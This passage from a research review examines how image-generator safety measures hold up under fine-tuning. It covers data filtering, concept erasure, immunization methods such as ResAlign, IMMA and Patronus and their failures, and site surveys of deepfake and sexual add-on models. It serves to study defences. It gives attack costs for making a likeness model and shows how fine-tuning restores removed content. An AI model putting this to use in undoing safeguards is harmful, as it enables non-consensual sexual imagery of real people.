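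SafeCLIP, the safer text encoder, kept most of its advantage over T5-Gemma. In the shorter test, the filtered model went from 9.2% to 18.6% with SafeCLIP and from 15.8% to 24.5% with T5-Gemma, and the gap narrowed from 6.6 points to 5.9. The encoder was frozen, so fine-tuning could not change it. However, ordinary CLIP also scored lower than T5-Gemma before fine-tuning, and the researchers did not fine-tune a model with ordinary CLIP. Some of the lasting advantage may therefore come from CLIP in general rather than SafeCLIP specifically.

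These results don't clearly show that filtering lasts longer than erasure. Kim and colleagues fully fine-tuned a model from which ESD had erased nudity. The model kept 65% of its advantage over the never-erased model after training on Pokémon and 28% after training on anime illustrations. Filtering kept between a third and 70%, depending on the comparison. The models, prompts and fine-tuning pictures all differed, so the similarity may be a coincidence. A fair test would compare filtering and erasure of the same content in the same model.

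Friedrich and colleagues also don't break down the rates after fine-tuning by category, so the rise could be mostly violence or mostly nudity, a difference that matters for NCII. They tested only harmless fine-tuning, not deliberate attempts to teach the model unsafe content, and they did not test reward-based training.

The lead author, Felix Friedrich, works at Black Forest Labs, which also supplied computing power. The company filters its training data and publishes its model weights, so the finding that fine-tuning weakens filtering is unfavorable to it. The suggestion that newer models score worse partly because they produce better images is more favorable to the company and should be tested independently.

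### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Developers had a legal reason to filter training data long before anyone measured how filtering affects safety. Versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned web images, compiled by the German non-profit LAION. At the Stanford Internet Observatory, Thiel searched the dataset for child sexual abuse images, mainly by comparing digital fingerprints of the pictures with those of known material (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, 2023). He found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. LAION took the dataset offline.

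The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the Stanford researchers searched about 32 million entries and considered their count "a significant undercount". LAION (2024) later compared the whole dataset with more than 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, which it calls an upper bound. The two descriptions are compatible because LAION's figure is a ceiling only for material that those organisations already knew about, and fingerprints can't find uncatalogued abuse images. Some of the removed links were probably dead.

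Even 2,236 links are only about four in every ten million. If the share of unsafe pictures matters most, material this rare would do little to a model's general behaviour. The Stanford researchers, quoted by 404 Media, said the abuse images probably had some influence, but that a model can also combine what it has learned separately about sex and about children. They were also concerned that repeated copies could reinforce the likeness of a particular victim. Removing known abuse images is necessary in any case, because possessing them is a crime and harms the people in them. But a model trained without them can still combine the two concepts, and to reduce that ability, a developer has to remove legal pornography too.

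### The filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI did this in November 2022, a year before the Stanford findings. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, gave the combination problem as the reason. An open model could not contain both children and explicit content, he told users, so the company had to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW", as The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports. (NSFW, "not safe for work", is internet shorthand for explicit material.)

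According to the *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, Stability AI trained the new model from scratch on a part of LAION-5B, after removing pictures that a classifier gave more than a 0.1 chance of being explicit. This strict threshold would have caught nearly all of the known abuse images, since LAION found that the great majority of them scored above 0.99. It also caught many harmless pictures. Stability AI concedes in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset" and made people harder to draw. Two weeks after the release, the company loosened the filter and fine-tuned the model on the larger set to make version 2.1.

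This seems to conflict with *No Safe Dose*, which found that filtering did not reduce quality. But Friedrich and colleagues removed only 1.2% of their pictures and measured quality mostly on captions of everyday scenes. The loss in quality probably depends on how many harmless pictures of people the developer is willing to discard.

Some users accused Stability AI of censorship, and The Decoder reports that one group planned to raise money for models without restrictions. Mostaque replied that people could fine-tune explicit content back in, and that adding content to a model is much easier than taking it out. The company evidently did not expect the filter's effect to survive retraining.

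Many users didn't need to retrain Stable Diffusion 2.0 because they could keep using version 1.5. The Stanford researchers attributed 1.5's continued popularity for explicit pictures to "widespread dissatisfaction" with 2.0, according to The Register. In December 2023, Thiel urged legitimate platforms to stop offering 1.5 for download (Fortune, 2023). Almost a year later, in a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), the child-safety group Thorn still named models based on 1.5 as the most popular means of making CSAM in dark-web communities. None of this measures how well the filter in 2.0 holds up under fine-tuning, but a filtered release evidently offers little protection while an unfiltered predecessor is as easy to get and users prefer it.

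Filtering may not have made Stable Diffusion 2.0 safer at release than an erased model. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* reports that its erasure method, ESD, removed more nudity than the filtered training of 2.0 did. The comparison covers only the models before any fine-tuning, though, and harmless fine-tuning can restore much of what ESD removes.

### What Black Forest Labs discloses

*Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), a post about the FLUX.2 models, is Black Forest Labs' fullest account of its safety measures. The company filters its training data for several kinds of nude and pornographic material and for known CSAM. It works on the CSAM filtering with the Internet Watch Foundation, which it joined in March 2025, as the charity announced in *IWF and Black Forest Labs join forces to combat harmful AI-generated content* (2025). After filtering, the company fine-tunes the models to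 suppress sexual images of real people and of children.

Black Forest Labs does not publish the share of pictures it removed, the classifiers it used or their thresholds. Its *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), which California law requires, has one sentence on filtering out harmful and illegal content. Its *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the newer FLUX 3, is almost as general, and the European Union's form requires only a general description. The European Open Source AI Index found no list of data sources for FLUX.2, and NVIDIA's *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b*, a model card for a smaller version, lists the quantity of training data as undisclosed. By contrast, Stability AI named its dataset, classifier and threshold in 2022, so an outside researcher could check roughly what the filter had removed.

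Without such details, nobody outside Black Forest Labs can tell how much of FLUX.2's safety comes from filtering and how much from the later fine-tuning. The company's own tests suggest that much of it comes from fine-tuning, which cut the models' vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions. That would be a concern if this suppression can be undone as easily as concept erasure often can. The company acknowledges that the evaluation could not directly measure resistance to fine-tuning or LoRAs. It expects its safeguards to be harder to remove than those of other models, but gives no test results to support this. Its disclosures also can't substitute for disclosures from Alibaba or Tencent, whose open image models compete with FLUX.

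### Filtered language models

The best evidence that filtering can have a lasting effect comes from text models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on unfiltered text and some on text without documents about potentially dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. They tested the models on questions about biology related to biological weapons, chosen to be informative but not themselves dangerous.

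Fine-tuning the filtered models on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not give them the missing knowledge. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of unwanted topics. Filtering clearly outlasted later removal in this test, a direct comparison that image research lacks. The filtered models also held up well against deliberate retraining on the missing biology for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers report that this is more than ten times the resistance of earlier methods.

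There are good reasons to doubt that image models would do as well. O'Brien and colleagues think that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. They tested another group's models, trained on text filtered for harmful content, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Nudity seems to fall between the two. A model has to learn what a naked body looks like, and in *No Safe Dose* nudity and sexual content responded more consistently to filtering than any other category. But swimwear photos, paintings and medical pictures show much of the same anatomy, whereas a model can't piece together a laboratory finding from unrelated articles.

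Training data is also easier to get for nudity than for biology. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting good data to be an attacker's main obstacle, and cite a cost of over $200,000 for creating the biology collection they used and its related tests. Someone who wants to teach an image model to generate nudity can find pictures online for free.

Even the filtered language models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and they answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Newer image models such as FLUX.2 accept pictures as well as text, so a user may be able to supply some of what the developer filtered out without retraining the model.

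## Training designed to resist later fine-tuning

A developer can try to make a model resist later fine-tuning by simulating that fine-tuning during safety training. Software copies the model, fine-tunes the copy as a user might, measures how much unsafe content has come back, and adjusts the original so that less comes back next time.

Some researchers use such simulations to try to keep a model safe when people fine-tune it on harmless pictures. Others try to make deliberate fine-tuning on harmful pictures fail, which is much harder because an attacker can keep changing the method until something works.

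### How ResAlign works

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, present ResAlign, a method meant mainly for harmless fine-tuning. It trains the model's weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$H(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta) + \beta\left[H(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - H(\theta)\right]$$

$H$ is low when the model is bad at removing noise from a set of sexually explicit pictures, and therefore bad at drawing such pictures. $R$ measures how far the model's predictions for harmless prompts have moved from the original model's. $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ is the weights after a simulated round of fine-tuning, so the last term measures how much of the explicit content comes back. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms.

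Ordinary concept erasure uses only the first two terms. In the earlier linear example, the third term is zero if the erasure leaves the output for the harmless prompt $b$ unchanged, because fine-tuning on $b$ then has no error to correct.

The hard part is working out how a change to $\theta$ will affect $H(\theta_{\text{FT}})$, since many training steps lie between the two. Tracing the effect through every step takes so much memory that one data-centre graphics card could handle only three steps. Li, Gu and colleagues instead assume that fine-tuning fits the user's pictures while staying close to where it started:

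$$\theta_{\text{FT}} = \arg\min_{\theta'} \; L_{\text{FT}}(\theta') + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert^2$$

Here $L_{\text{FT}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the user's pictures, and $\gamma$ sets how far the weights may move. This is a reasonable approximation for short fine-tuning, which changes the weights only slightly. It leads to a formula for the direction in which to adjust $\theta$:

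$$\nabla_\theta H(\theta_{\text{FT}}) = (I + \gamma K)^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_{\text{FT}}} H(\theta_{\text{FT}})$$

The matrix $K$ is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, which describes how strongly the user's pictures constrain the weights in each direction. In a direction with zero curvature, the developer's change survives in full because fine-tuning doesn't pull the weights back. With $\gamma = 1$ and a curvature of 0.5, only two thirds of the change survives. The formula therefore favours changes that survive fine-tuning.

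A simpler approach is to assume that every change survives in full. This shortened training by about eight minutes, but the unsafe rate after fine-tuning on one of the test sets was 16%, compared with 7% for the full formula.

The developer doesn't know how users will fine-tune the model, so ResAlign averages over several simulated fine-tuning runs that differ in their pictures, training method and length. Most of the benefit seems to come from this variety. Without the new term, the unsafe rate after fine-tuning was 22.7%. Adding the term with a fixed simulation lowered it to 18.3%, varying the pictures lowered it to 3.2%, and varying the training method as well lowered it to 1.9%.

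A model trained to resist only one method of fine-tuning was less resistant to the other. When training simulated only full fine-tuning, the unsafe rate was 2.8% after full fine-tuning and 8.4% after LoRA. When it simulated only LoRA, the rate was 9.6% after full fine-tuning and 4.5% after LoRA. When it simulated both, the rate was 3.0% after full fine-tuning and 5.1% after LoRA.

### How much safety ResAlign keeps

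In the main test, Li, Gu and colleagues removed sexual content from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fully fine-tuned the model for 200 steps on either pictures of people and art styles from DreamBench++ or pictures made by Stable Diffusion users from DiffusionDB. They then used NudeNet to check for nudity in the images the model generated from 931 prompts in the sexual part of I2P.

ResAlign has been compared with ordinary erasure methods and with three others that also aim to resist fine-tuning. The first, from Pan, Gao and colleagues' *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*, trains a model to represent harmful and harmless pictures very differently, which should make the harmful ones harder to relearn. The second, Meta-Unlearning, trains a model to lose related harmless abilities if someone retrains it on the removed content. The third,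 IMMA, makes a chosen concept hard to learn.

The original model's unsafe rate was 36.0%. These are the rates for the safety-trained models, in percent:

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResAlign | 0.1 | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| RECE | 4.3 | 7.4 | 11.6 |
| IMMA | not reported | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| Meta-Unlearning | not reported | 11.3 | 15.2 |
| ESD | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
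| Pan and colleagues, better version | 7.9 | 22.4 | 24.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8 | 10.4 | 29.8 |
| SafeGen | 12.0 | 31.5 | 33.4 |

ResAlign had the lowest rate throughout, but much of its lead comes from starting near zero. On DiffusionDB, its rate rose by 6.7 points, compared with 7.3 for RECE, an ordinary erasure method. RECE ended up slightly safer than IMMA and Meta-Unlearning. It also ranked first overall in the SPQR benchmark, so its good result here is probably not due to chance.

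ResAlign can also use another method's erasure objective in place of $H$, which gives a fairer test of how well it resists fine-tuning. With ESD's objective, it started at 6.1%, close to ordinary ESD, and rose to 8.2% and 11.8%, roughly half of ESD's final rates. The comparison is inexact because this version went through LoRA fine-tuning and ordinary ESD went through full fine-tuning.

The very low starting rate comes from training the model to be bad at explicit pictures. It answers explicit prompts with mosaics, streaks and distorted bodies, which NudeNet presumably counts as safe. Li, Gu and colleagues report that harmless prompts that resemble explicit ones sometimes get the same result. On everyday scenes the damage was small, with an FID of 18.2 compared with 16.9 for the original model.

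The most realistic tests fine-tuned the model on a particular dog, an art style, Pokémon or a person's face, each with a different method. The unsafe rate of ResAlign's model never rose above 0.5%, while the original model's stayed between 32% and 36% after the same training. ResAlign's model learned the new subjects nearly as well as the original did, so the protection didn't interfere with ordinary use.

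The method also worked on four other models, including the larger SDXL and two popular user-made models. After LoRA fine-tuning, their unsafe rates were between 3% and 9%. Preparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 58 minutes on one data-centre graphics card, compared with 14 minutes for ESD.

All of these tests cover only sexual content. The unsafe rate stayed low in runs of up to 500 fine-tuning steps, but Kim and colleagues trained their cartoon models for 5,000 steps. A long run could take the weights outside the range where ResAlign's approximation holds.

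Li, Gu and colleagues suggest that ResAlign works by finding a flat region, where small changes to the weights have little effect on $H$. Their proof assumes that fine-tuning moves the weights in random directions. That assumption seems doubtful, because in the small networks that Kodama and colleagues studied, fine-tuning moved the weights almost exactly back along the path of the erasure. But ResAlign doesn't depend on the proof, because its simulations use real fine-tuning.

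### Adding protection to a model that is already erased

Aladawi and colleagues follow an ordinary erasure with extra training, called projected gradient unlearning, to protect chosen harmless prompts. This training needs no simulation and takes about six minutes.

The researchers compared it with Meta-Unlearning on ESD models, using one art style and one object. They fine-tuned each model in stages and recorded the highest share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept:

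| Erased concept | ESD alone (%) | With projected gradient unlearning (%) | With Meta-Unlearning (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Van Gogh's style | 71.4 | 28.6 | 35.2 |
| Golf balls | 75.0 | 40.0 | 22.5 |

Aladawi and colleagues count a concept as having returned only if this share reaches 30% and a second condition is met. They therefore report that their own method protected Van Gogh's style completely and that Meta-Unlearning failed, although the two results differ by less than seven points. They conclude that their method suits styles and Meta-Unlearning suits objects, but one style and one object are too few to establish that. They didn't test nudity.

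The paper also describes the method as guaranteeing that later fine-tuning can't undo the erasure. The mathematics doesn't support this, because it restricts only the developer's extra training, and the user can later change the weights in any direction. How long the protection lasts therefore has to be tested, and in the paper's own experiments the model did become able to generate golf balls again.

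The two groups disagree about the cost of Meta-Unlearning. Aladawi and colleagues give about 2 hours, while Li, Gu and colleagues measured 12.

### Immunization as a two-level problem

ResAlign also gives some protection against deliberate retraining. When explicit pictures made up a fifth or more of the fine-tuning set, models protected by most of the older methods produced unsafe images nearly as often as the original model, while ResAlign's model did so clearly less often. But when the researchers used only explicit pictures, its unsafe rate reached about 24% in one set of tests, two thirds of the original model's. They think perfect resistance may be impossible, since an attacker can always teach the model the removed content as if it were new, and image models learn new things from very few pictures.

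Immunization is aimed directly at such an attacker. Let $E$ be the model's error at drawing the harmful content, $\theta$ the weights that the developer releases, and $\phi$ the weights that the attacker trains. The developer then solves

$$\max_{\theta}\; E(\theta, \phi^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; E(\theta, \phi)$$

In the inner problem, a simulated attacker starts from the released weights and trains until the error is as low as possible. In the outer problem, the developer looks for weights that leave even this attacker with a large error.

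Besides resistance to harmful fine-tuning, *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires that the model still do its ordinary job well and that people still be able to fine-tune it for harmless purposes. Without these two conditions, scrambling a model's weights would count as a solution, because a scrambled model is useless but very hard to turn into anything harmful.

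A developer can simulate only some of the attacks that people might try. If $A_{\text{sim}}$ is the set of simulated attacks and $A_{\text{real}}$ is the larger set of possible ones, then

$$\min_{a \in A_{\text{real}}} E(\theta, a) \;\le\; \min_{a \in A_{\text{sim}}} E(\theta, a)$$

A real attacker's final error can therefore be lower than in the simulations, but never higher. The size of the difference depends on the method.

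### IMMA, GIFT, CLAMP and Patronus

The best-known method for image generators is *IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2023). It changes only the attention layers where the text enters the denoiser, and alternates between a step that simulates an attack and a step that makes the attack's result worse. Zheng and Yeh applied it to ESD models from which they had erased eight artists' styles or ten kinds of object, then tested whether LoRA could bring them back. They also tested it on sexual content and on attempts to teach an ordinary model new subjects. They report that IMMA made the unwanted learning harder in every case.

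Their measure, the similarity gap ratio, compares what an attacker gets from an immunized model with what the same attacker gets from an ordinary one:

$$\text{SGR} = 100 \times \frac{S_{\text{ordinary}} - S_{\text{immunized}}}{S_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

$S$ is the similarity between the fine-tuned model's pictures and real examples of the target. If an attacker reaches a similarity of 0.60 with the ordinary model and 0.45 with the immunized one, the ratio is 25. A ratio of zero means immunization made no difference, and a negative ratio means the immunized model learned the target better.

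*GIFT* and CLAMP are meant to protect against a wider range of attackers. *GIFT* (2025) is designed to block harmful fine-tuning of diffusion models while keeping safe concepts intact. Li, Wang and colleagues describe it as not tied to any one fine-tuning method. CLAMP (2026) changes how the model's weights respond to training, so that even thousands of steps towards the harmful target make little progress. It also works on image classifiers and language models.

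*PATRONUS* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) changes the decoder as well as the denoiser. The decoder learns to turn the compressed version of an explicit picture into a blank image, which builds an output filter into a part the model needs for every picture. The researchers then train both parts against simulated fine-tuning.

In a test of Patronus on sexual content, people judged that 3% of I2P prompts produced an unsafe picture, with five attempts at each prompt, compared with 9% for ESD and 40% for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. The quality of harmless pictures hardly changed.

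After fine-tuning on 200 explicit pictures, Patronus still produced almost nothing in response to explicit prompts. Its CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, stayed at about 17.5, near the 15.7 that a plain black picture gets. The scores for ESD and SafeGen rose above 32 within ten rounds of training. Patronus began to fail when an attacker used more than 2,000 pictures and 500 rounds. Li, Pang and colleagues estimate that Patronus makes an attacker use ten times as much data and 25 times as much computation.

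The length of the simulated attack seems to matter a great deal. IMMA simulates one step at a time, and Patronus simulates 20. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (Kang, Park and Ahn, 2026) compared short and long simulations for a related protection, in which a model refuses to edit pictures that their owners have marked with a faint pattern. A model trained with simulations of three to five steps lost its protection after the attacker's first pass through the data, while one trained with much longer simulations kept most of its protection after 20 passes.

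The longer simulations also made the model worse at reproducing ordinary pictures. Its fidelity score fell from 30.9 to 25.7 decibels, meaning the average squared error roughly tripled. A second training run kept noticeably less protection than the first, so the benefit of long simulations may be less dependable than the main result suggests.

All of these methods also work only if the attacker can't get an unprotected copy of the model. Kang and colleagues state this condition, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 doesn't meet it.

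### The November 2026 re-test

Researchers who develop an immunization method usually test it against attackers much like the one they simulated. Li, Wang and colleagues re-tested four methods against attackers whose data, training choices or starting point for training differed from those of the simulated attacker. They tested IMMA and CLAMP on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the styles of five artists.

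For one artist, IMMA's similarity gap ratio fell from 23.57 to −1.53 when the attacker's data differed from the data used for immunization, the worst result for either method. The immunized model then learned the style as well as an ordinary model did. For the same artist and the same kind of difference, CLAMP's ratio fell from 37.18 to 31.92.

The following table gives the average ratio over the five artists, using the most damaging version of each difference:

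| Attacker | IMMA | CLAMP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As the defender assumed | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| Different data | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Different training choices | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Different starting point | 8.1 | 9.6 |

IMMA lost between 60% and 83% of its protection, and CLAMP between 47% and 69%. Some individual results varied widely between runs, but the averages all fell substantially. The lower ratios reflect a real loss of protection, because when the training choices or the starting point changed, immunized models learned the styles better, while ordinary models learned them about as well as before.

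MIMA, a version of IMMA that covers several concepts at once, did even worse. Its average ratio fell from 20.8 to −5.3 when the attacker made different training choices. The fourth method, CONDNUM, which protects image classifiers, also lost its protection in most of the tests.

Li, Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to overfitting: each method learned to resist only the attacker in its simulations. If so, a defender who simulates the right attacker should get most of the protection back. They tried this with one of the changed training choices, and it didn't help. IMMA's average ratio was 6.0 with the matching simulation and 6.8 without it, and CLAMP's was 14.7 with it and 20.6 without it. Overfitting therefore can't be the whole explanation. Some of the changes probably make the attack stronger in general, which better simulations won't necessarily fix.

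The re-test is independent of IMMA but not of CLAMP, because Chris Thomas is an author of both the CLAMP paper and the re-test. If anything, his involvement makes the poor results for CLAMP more believable. The researchers didn't test GIFT, Patronus or ResAlign, so the only results for those methods come from their own developers.

The image tests also used artists' styles, not nudity or abuse. A similarity ratio can't be converted into a rate of unsafe images, and it may overstate how well a defence works against abusive images. A copy of a painter's style that is 20% less accurate may be a poor imitation, but a sexual image of a real person can do the same harm at somewhat lower quality.

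Developers of similar methods for language models report the same weakness. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) states that protection may weaken when the harmful behaviour differs substantially from the examples used in immunization, and that more aggressive fine-tuning can still reduce safety.

### Whether a higher cost deters people

Defenders can reply that protection doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. Li, Gu and colleagues argue that most fine-tuning is harmless, and that protection makes unsafe content harder to recover for the people who want it. Someone acting on impulse, with little skill and a home computer, might give up if the usual method fails.

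The measured increases in the computation and data an attacker needs are large as multiples but small in absolute terms. Breaking Patronus takes 25 times as much computation as breaking older methods, but those took fewer than 20 rounds of training. The resulting 500 rounds are a tenth of the steps that Kim and colleagues used to teach a model a cartoon style, although the work per step may differ. Explicit pictures are free and plentiful, so needing ten times as many is a minor obstacle. Kang and colleagues call their own result "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security".

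Sharing further weakens the argument that making fine-tuning more expensive will deter casual users. If one person removes a model's protection and publishes the result, everyone else can download it for free, and casual users are the most likely to rely on what others have made. Deterrence would then depend on whether model-sharing sites remove such files.

None of the studies above measures whether making a model harder to fine-tune changes what people do with it. They measure how many pictures, how many training steps and how much computing time an attacker needs, and the attackers are the researchers themselves. To measure deterrence, someone would have to compare what users do after a protected release and after a similar unprotected one, for example by counting the explicit add-ons they publish for each. Even that comparison could mislead if people avoided the protected model, as many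 did with the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0.

It is also unclear whether any widely used open image model has shipped with this kind of training. All the tests described here used models that the researchers had altered themselves, mostly versions of Stable Diffusion. Black Forest Labs hasn't disclosed enough about FLUX.2 to show whether it was trained this way.

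## What surveys of model-sharing sites have counted

Model-sharing sites provide some evidence of what people use fine-tuning for, which the experiments described so far do not show. The sites publish a name, tags, a description and often a download count for each model. Researchers have collected these records in bulk but have rarely run the models, partly because a model of a real person could produce the kind of image they are worried about. The surveys therefore mostly count what creators wrote about their models.

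### Models of real people

For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched Civitai for models that their creators had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, uploaded between November 2022 and December 2024 and downloaded 14.9 million times in total. Four in five were LoRAs. Nearly all of the tagged models they looked at were meant to draw a recognisable real person, and most had that person's name in the title. Not everyone depicted was famous. More than 1,000 models also had an Instagram tag, and one of the people had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

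Their best-known figure, that 96% of models of real people depict women, comes from a separate sample of 15,349 Stable Diffusion and FLUX models from Civitai and Hugging Face, which left out models with few downloads. The researchers judged each model by its name and description, and found that about 2,080 depicted real people. The sample wasn't random, because it included only models with the base model's name in their title. But 97 of the 100 most downloaded models in the larger Civitai set were also of women, so the figure is probably about right for the whole site.

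On Civitai, 35% of the FLUX models in the sample depicted real people, compared with 11% of the Stable Diffusion models. Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, when FLUX.1 came out. A better base model may have attracted people who wanted convincing likenesses, although the timing alone doesn't prove it.

The count's main weakness is that it can't show how many of the models were made or used for sexual images. Only about 120 of the 34,439 were tagged "nude" or "nsfw", while almost 5,000 were tagged "sexy". Civitai already prohibited sexual pictures of real people on its pages, so creators had a reason not to state that purpose. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images themselves, for ethical reasons.

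Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, studied 231,252 models and 40.6 million images on Civitai over almost the same period. They used a different label, the site's own "person of interest" flag, which was on 33,804 adapters (LoRAs and similar add-ons), or 15% of all those on the site. They also used a language model to help identify 16,078 different people from the models' names. The two studies' counts agree closely, so the total doesn't seem to depend on which label is used. However, both counts rely on Civitai's records, and the flag may partly reflect the tags that creators chose.

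### What a likeness model costs

According to Hawkins and colleagues, making a model of a particular person can take as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Such cards are expensive, but shops sell them for home computers. The researchers took these figures from model descriptions and online tutorials and didn't test them. Some of the most popular models used about 200 photographs, so 20 may be enough for a likeness but not for a good one. Even if the process took several times as many photographs and as much time, that would deter few people who already had the equipment.

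Someone without the equipment or skill to fine-tune a model can pay another user to do it. Civitai has let users post paid requests, called bounties, since October 2023. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, found that requests for adult material paid $6.00 on average and other requests $5.30. These averages cover every kind of request, not just those for likeness models, and some people also paid outside the official system.

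*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports that newer tools can make a sexual picture or video of someone from a single photograph, so a likeness model may no longer be necessary. The number of likeness models could therefore fall without abuse falling.

### Requests, training captions and posted images

Ghosh and colleagues collected all 4,847 requests that Civitai showed publicly for October 2023 to January 2025. Most of them (2,984) were for LoRAs, which can be reused, and about half as many were for finished images. About 48% of the requests involved adult material, which here includes graphic violence, and the weekly share had passed half by September 2024.

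The researchers found 323 requests for real people, 289 of them for women. Only 24 of the 323 openly involved adult material. This is probably an undercount, because the language model they used to sort the requests does not process very explicit pictures, so they gave it only the titles and descriptions of requests that included them. A buyer can also use a LoRA to make sexual pictures even if the example pictures in the request showed the person clothed.

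Wagner and Cetinic found more direct evidence of what people train on by checking the 40,000 most downloaded models and adapters on Civitai for the captions of their training pictures, which training software often saves inside the finished file. About half of the files with readable captions had at least one tag from a list of sexual terms. One such tag can come from a single picture, and automatic taggers, which make mistakes, wrote most of the captions. Still, if the figure is roughly right, about half of the popular add-ons had at least some sexual training data, whether or not their creators thought about the base model's safety, and the experiments with entirely harmless training pictures describe only the rest.

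The pictures that users posted on Civitai also became more explicit. The site rated 41% of them as not safe for work in January 2023 and 80% in December 2024. That rating covers everything above the mildest of five levels, so a picture of someone in revealing clothes counts. The classifiers behind such ratings also wrongly flag women more often than men, and most of the people in the pictures are women. The rise may be real, but the figures cover only pictures that people chose to post on one site and leave out those they generated at home and didn't share.

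### The 23,947 models in *Monet*

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, surveyed eight sites instead of one or two. Their count covers models created between October 2022 and May 2026 and advertised for a use that at least one site prohibits or restricts.

Seven of the eight sites publish rules, and the researchers sorted the uses these prohibit or restrict into ten categories with 17 subcategories. They then searched all eight sites for 99 keywords based on the rules and found 42,906 candidates. They used GPT-5 to classify each candidate from its title, tags, description and sample pictures. It identified 28,948 as text-to-image models and labelled 23,947 of these as advertised for at least one prohibited or restricted use. Of those, 22,806 were LoRAs and 1,141 were complete models.

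These are the largest subcategories:

| Advertised use | Models |
| --- | --- |
| Sexualised poses, angles or props | 17,499 |
| Explicit anatomy, fluids or fetishes | 9,623 |
| Intellectual property infringement | 9,065 |
| Sexual content in a realistic style | 5,934 |
| Minors in sexual contexts | 1,105 |
| Coercive or illegal sexual acts | 949 |
| Likenesses of real people | 935 |
| Cruel violence and abuse | 731 |

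Many models appear in more than one row, and each of the other nine subcategories has fewer than 200.

The total is a poor measure of how many dangerous models exist, because many of the models counted produce adult content that is lawful in many countries. Only three of the seven sites restrict sexualised poses, the largest subcategory, and Civitai, which hosts the most models in the count, isn't one of them, so a model can be counted without breaking its site's rules.

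The copyright cases inflate the total further. Some of the earliest models counted draw characters from Pokémon and Naruto. Kim and colleagues used similar pictures as harmless training data, so the count includes as harmful a kind of fine-tuning that they treated as benign. Both classifications make sense, because copyright owners and safety researchers have different concerns.

Wang and colleagues also counted each version and copy as a separate model. One archive site accounts for 8,318 of the models, all copied from elsewhere. The number of distinct models must therefore be considerably lower than 23,947, but the paper doesn't give it. In a check of 500 models, about 12% of GPT-5's harm labels were wrong, in some cases because it had treated a warning against misuse as an advertisement.

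Other features of the method lower the total. A keyword search misses models whose creators disguise their wording, as well as models shared privately or on smaller sites. The researchers therefore consider their count a lower bound, but it is one only under their own broad definition of harm.

A looser search produced a similar total, with even less certainty about what the models do. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026) found more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face by searching for words often associated with abusive models. These words included "realistic" and "girl", and the researchers caution that such a word in a model's name is not a clear sign of its purpose.

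### Why 35,000 and 935 don't show a fall

Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 35,000 models of real people at the end of 2024, and Wang and colleagues counted 935 in May 2026. The difference between these counts does not mean that 97% of the models had disappeared.

Hawkins and colleagues included every model with Civitai's "Celebrity" tag, whether or not its wording suggested harm. Wang and colleagues found models only through keyword searches, and just ten of their keywords were for real-person likenesses. Their searches might have missed a model with an actress's name as its title and an innocent description.

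GPT-5 then had to recognise that the model depicted a real person. It overlooked harmful uses mainly because it hadn't recognised a person, group or copyrighted character. It could miss uncommon names, aliases, and names in which the creator had replaced letters with numbers. It also had to be highly confident before assigning the label.

Some of the difference could be a real fall, because Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. But the two methods are too different to tell how much. To measure the change, researchers would have to run the same search with the same definition at both dates.

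### Specialised models and their base models

Wang and colleagues also ran a sample of the models. They chose up to 11 from each subcategory, 170 in all, and compared them with 18 base models on 34 harmful prompts, two for each subcategory. Another AI model scored the harmfulness of every picture from 1 to 5, and its scores agreed fairly well with people's scores on a sample of 100. Many LoRAs have trigger words, which activate what the LoRA has learned, so the researchers tested the specialised models with and without them:

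| Models and prompts | Average harmfulness without trigger words | With trigger words |
| --- | --- | --- |
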